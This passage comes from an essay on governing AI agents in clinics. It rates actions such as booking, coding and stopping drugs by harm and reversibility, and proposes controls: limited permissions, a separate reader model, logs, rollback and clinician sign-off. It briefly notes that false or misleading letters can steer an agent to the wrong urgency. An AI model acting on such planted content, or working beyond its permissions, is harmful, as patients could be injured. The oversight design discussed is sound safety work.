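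"At the direction of" is a looser requirement than having a doctor approve every action. A doctor could direct an agent to renew a patient's blood-pressure tablets for a year without seeing the individual renewals. Doctronic's later stages might still fail the AMA's test, because the agreement does not require the patient's own doctor to direct the AI.

The AMA insisted in its August framework that humans remain in the loop, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). The AMA has an obvious interest in keeping doctors central, and its policies don't bind hospitals. Its demand for safety data is easier to defend on the merits than its demand that a physician always be in charge.

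### Schemes for grading autonomy

In October the AMA published a governance framework specifically for AI agents (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*). Its main principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). This allows an agent to gain autonomy over time, which the June principle seemed to rule out.

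Utah's pilots already work roughly this way, though their first stages cover too few cases to reveal rare errors.

The FDA refers developers to an older scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The scheme sorts software into four categories by how serious the patient's condition is and whether the output informs a decision, drives it, or directly treats or diagnoses. This separates a reminder about a blood test from software that chooses a treatment in intensive care. But the categories don't depend on whether staff can undo an action or whether anyone will check it later, and both matter a great deal for an agent that handles mail.

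### Action by action

The table below rates common actions on those points and on severity. The ratings are judgements for an ordinary clinic and an agent working from a letter or result that it cannot fully verify.

| Action | Possible harm | Can staff undo it? | When an error shows | Who might catch it later | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a document | Low, or high in the wrong chart | Yes | Days to years | Whoever next opens the chart | Agent files; a person closes anything abnormal |
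| Coding a diagnosis | Moderate | Yes, but copies spread | Weeks to years | Often nobody | Clinician signs off |
| Booking | Low, or high if urgent | Usually | Days to weeks | Patient or specialist | Agent books after a nurse checks urgency |
| Cancelling | Moderate | Only if the slot is still free | Days | Patient | Patient confirms |
| Changing contact details | Moderate | Yes | Weeks to months | Often nobody | Patient confirms |
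| Rejecting a referral | High | Not the lost time | Weeks to months | Often nobody | Clinician signs off |
| Releasing a result | Moderate | No | Minutes to months | Patient | Fixed rule for the result; sign-off for the explanation |
| Ordering a test | Low to high | Until the test happens | Days | Staff who perform it | Standing order for simple tests; otherwise sign-off |
| Starting or changing a drug | High | Until the first dose | Hours to months | Pharmacist or patient | Clinician signs off |
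| Stopping a drug | High | Yes, if someone notices | Days to months | Often nobody | Clinician signs off |
| Sending records out | Moderate to high | No | Often never | Usually nobody | Staff confirm recipient and purpose |

The rules and professional statements agree most on tests and drugs. American hospitals need a practitioner's signature on orders, the MHRA regulates agents that order tests by themselves, and the AMA wants a physician to direct any tool that prescribes. British guidance on voice tools assumes that a clinician reviews suggested codes. None of these sources sets a sign-off rule for bookings, contact details or rejected referrals, so the ratings for those actions are inferences from the cases.

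Filing a document is safe to automate when the name, date of birth and patient number all match. Marking it as dealt with is a separate action, even if the software does both with one click. Even a normal result may need a doctor, as it did after the diabetes recall. An agent could file everything but mark as dealt with only the results that a clinician's written rule covers.

A clinician should sign off on a diagnosis code because other software acts on it, as apparently happened with Annie's false diabetes diagnosis. An EHR could reduce this risk by marking the agent's codes as unconfirmed and hiding them from other programs until a clinician accepts them. The clinician could then review them at the patient's next visit, unless the diagnosis is urgent. A clinician should also sign off on removing a code, since a patient whose kidney disease disappears from the record may stop getting blood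 tests.

Most bookings don't need a doctor's approval. A patient who gets an unsuitable slot can ring up and change it, but a slot that comes too late can be dangerous. A clinic could let the agent move patients up the queue but never down, so that a misreading would more often waste an early appointment than delay an urgent one. A nurse would still have to read the letters for urgency, because the agent could miss a sentence and leave an urgent patient in the routine queue. Cancellations should be confirmed by the patient rather than a clinician, because the patient knows better whether they still want to come.

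Before changing a patient's contact details, an agent should check with the patient, using the details already in the record. A doctor's signature wouldn't help, since the doctor doesn't know where the patient lives. Suppose a hospital letter carries a patient's old address and the agent copies it over the new one. The next appointment letter, which would have revealed the error, goes to the old address. The patient misses the appointment, and the clinic removes them from its list for not attending.

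Rejecting a referral should wait for a clinician, even when the reason looks administrative. If the GP doesn't receive the rejection, the GP and the patient may still expect an appointment after the clinic has closed the case. If the letter lacks an insurance number or a scan, the agent can ask for it and leave the referral open. Only a person should be able to close the referral, and the clinic should make sure the GP has received the decision.

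Clinician sign-off makes more sense for an agent's explanation of a test result than for the release of the result itself. American rules against blocking access to records limit how long a hospital can hold back a result, so requiring sign-off before every release may be unlawful there. An agent can also do more damage with the explanation, by telling a patient that a worrying result is fine or that a harmless one is cancer. Memorial Hermann's clinicians edit these explanations before sending them.

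Tests vary too much for a single rule. A repeat blood test costs little and may expose a false result, so an agent that orders it under a standing order will often make the patient safer. A biopsy or a scan with an injected dye can itself harm the patient. Somebody also has to read the result of every test, and the agent should name that person when it places the order.

Changes to drugs need the most caution. When an agent starts a drug, a pharmacist sees the prescription and the patient sees the tablets, but the pharmacy may receive nothing when the agent stops one. A mistake may then go unnoticed until the patient gets worse, as happened to the veteran whose prednisone was missing from the record. Stopping a drug therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as starting one, even though it can look like the safe choice after a worrying result. For the potassium result of 6.8, the agent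 should contact the GP or the doctor on call at once and let them decide what to do about the ramipril.

Renewals are somewhat different because a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose. For many renewals, it may be reasonable for a clinician to review the agent's action afterwards, provided there is enough evidence for each group of drugs, the agent can't change the dose, and it refers any doubtful case to a clinician.

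Staff can't recall records once they have sent them, so someone should first check that the recipient really treats patients. Records staff or the network should do this, because a clinician is poorly placed to judge a distant company. The agent could still send a summary to a specialist the patient's doctor has just chosen, using the address in the clinic's directory. It should not be able to send records to an address from an incoming letter.

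### Limits on what the agent can do

Permissions limit what an agent can do even when its model makes the wrong decision, as they did in Kearns's experiment. A clinic should therefore give an agent only the permissions its job requires, starting with read access and adding one kind of action at a time.

Access scopes are too coarse for some of the controls in the table, since they don't normally distinguish a routine slot from an urgent one. The clinic's own software has to apply finer rules. It could refuse a prescription renewal at a different dose, hold any booking that moves a patient to a later date, or stop the agent after 50 record transfers in a day. The transfer limit would prompt someone to check before a mistake affected thousands of people, though reaching it would not prove that any transfer was wrong.

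Another option is to separate reading from acting. One model reads the letter and can only fill in a form with fixed choices, such as the specialty and the urgency. A conventional program uses the form to book a slot. A false or misleading letter might still produce the wrong urgency, as the experiments with false statements suggest, but it could not make the program cancel a prescription. The form loses details it has no field for, so a nurse may still need to open the letter.

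### Confirming with the sender

Some instructions are surprising enough to justify calling the sender, even if the letter passes the agent's checks. Examples are a specialist's request to stop a drug the patient has taken for years, or the first referral from an unknown practice. As with a doubtful fax, staff should take the phone number from a directory or an earlier verified contact, not from the letter.

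A call establishes who wrote the letter and whether they meant it, but not whether they were right, so it would not have exposed the faulty diabetes results. Calls also take time, so a clinic should decide in advance which requests need one. An agent can prepare for the call by showing the letter's request beside the patient's record.

### Logs and undo

Yvette Khozam, a pharmacist who leads on electronic prescribing at a London NHS trust, wants clinical teams to own "versioning, audit trails and rollback" for AI tools (*We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, 2025). This makes sense because clinical teams are the first to hear that a patient got the wrong letter. If they have to ask a supplier what the agent did, the same error may reach more patients while they wait.

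A useful log would record the original document, the model version, the action, the name of anyone who approved it and whether that person opened the document. A clinic could then find every letter that a faulty version handled, or identify a reviewer who approves everything within a few seconds.

Reversing a change is harder than deleting an entry, as the VA's wrong drug identifiers and DeVuono's false vaccination records showed. An agent's log should therefore list every system and person that received the change, so that a correction can reach them all.

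A clinic can also delay many actions. If it holds codes and non-urgent letters until the next morning, staff have a few hours in which they can easily undo a mistake. This won't work for an urgent result, and it achieves little if nobody checks the queue before morning.

### The case against sign-off on everything

Requiring a clinician to approve every action can harm patients by delaying their care. If an agent proposes 200 bookings a week and each waits a day for approval, patients wait a combined 200 extra days. A day's delay hardly matters for most knee pain, but a high potassium result that arrives on a Friday evening can't wait until Monday. Requiring approval for every action is dangerous when no clinician is available to give it.

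Requiring approval also uses up clinicians' attention. Reviewers miss many errors even when they have few drafts to check, and a clinician who has approved 150 correct filings is unlikely to read the next item, a drug change, as carefully as it deserves. The FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions adds a further difficulty. Waiting for approval harms the patient most in an emergency, when the person approving is also least able to check. Standing orders avoid some of this problem because clinicians set the rule when they have time to think.

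Clinician sign-off matters most when an agent is new, because nobody yet knows how often it misreads that clinic's letters, and patients have not agreed to take part in testing it. Sign-off also lets the clinic count mistakes it would otherwise miss, since clinicians correct them as they review. A clinic that stops requiring approval for bookings after three good months should still check a sample of them, or it will lose its best source of information about later errors.

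A doctor who signs a prescription is also normally responsible for it, and a patient may reasonably want a person to be responsible. But a signature given in ten seconds mostly shifts blame to the doctor. It would be unfair to hold clinicians responsible for an omission they could have found only by opening a document the clinic gave them no time to read.

On balance, clinicians should sign off on new diagnoses, rejected referrals, riskier tests and drug changes, while patients or other staff confirm the facts they know best. A clinic can reasonably start by requiring approval for more actions and relax this slowly, as long as reviewers have time to open the source document. If it can't give them that time, it should not let the agent take those actions until it can.
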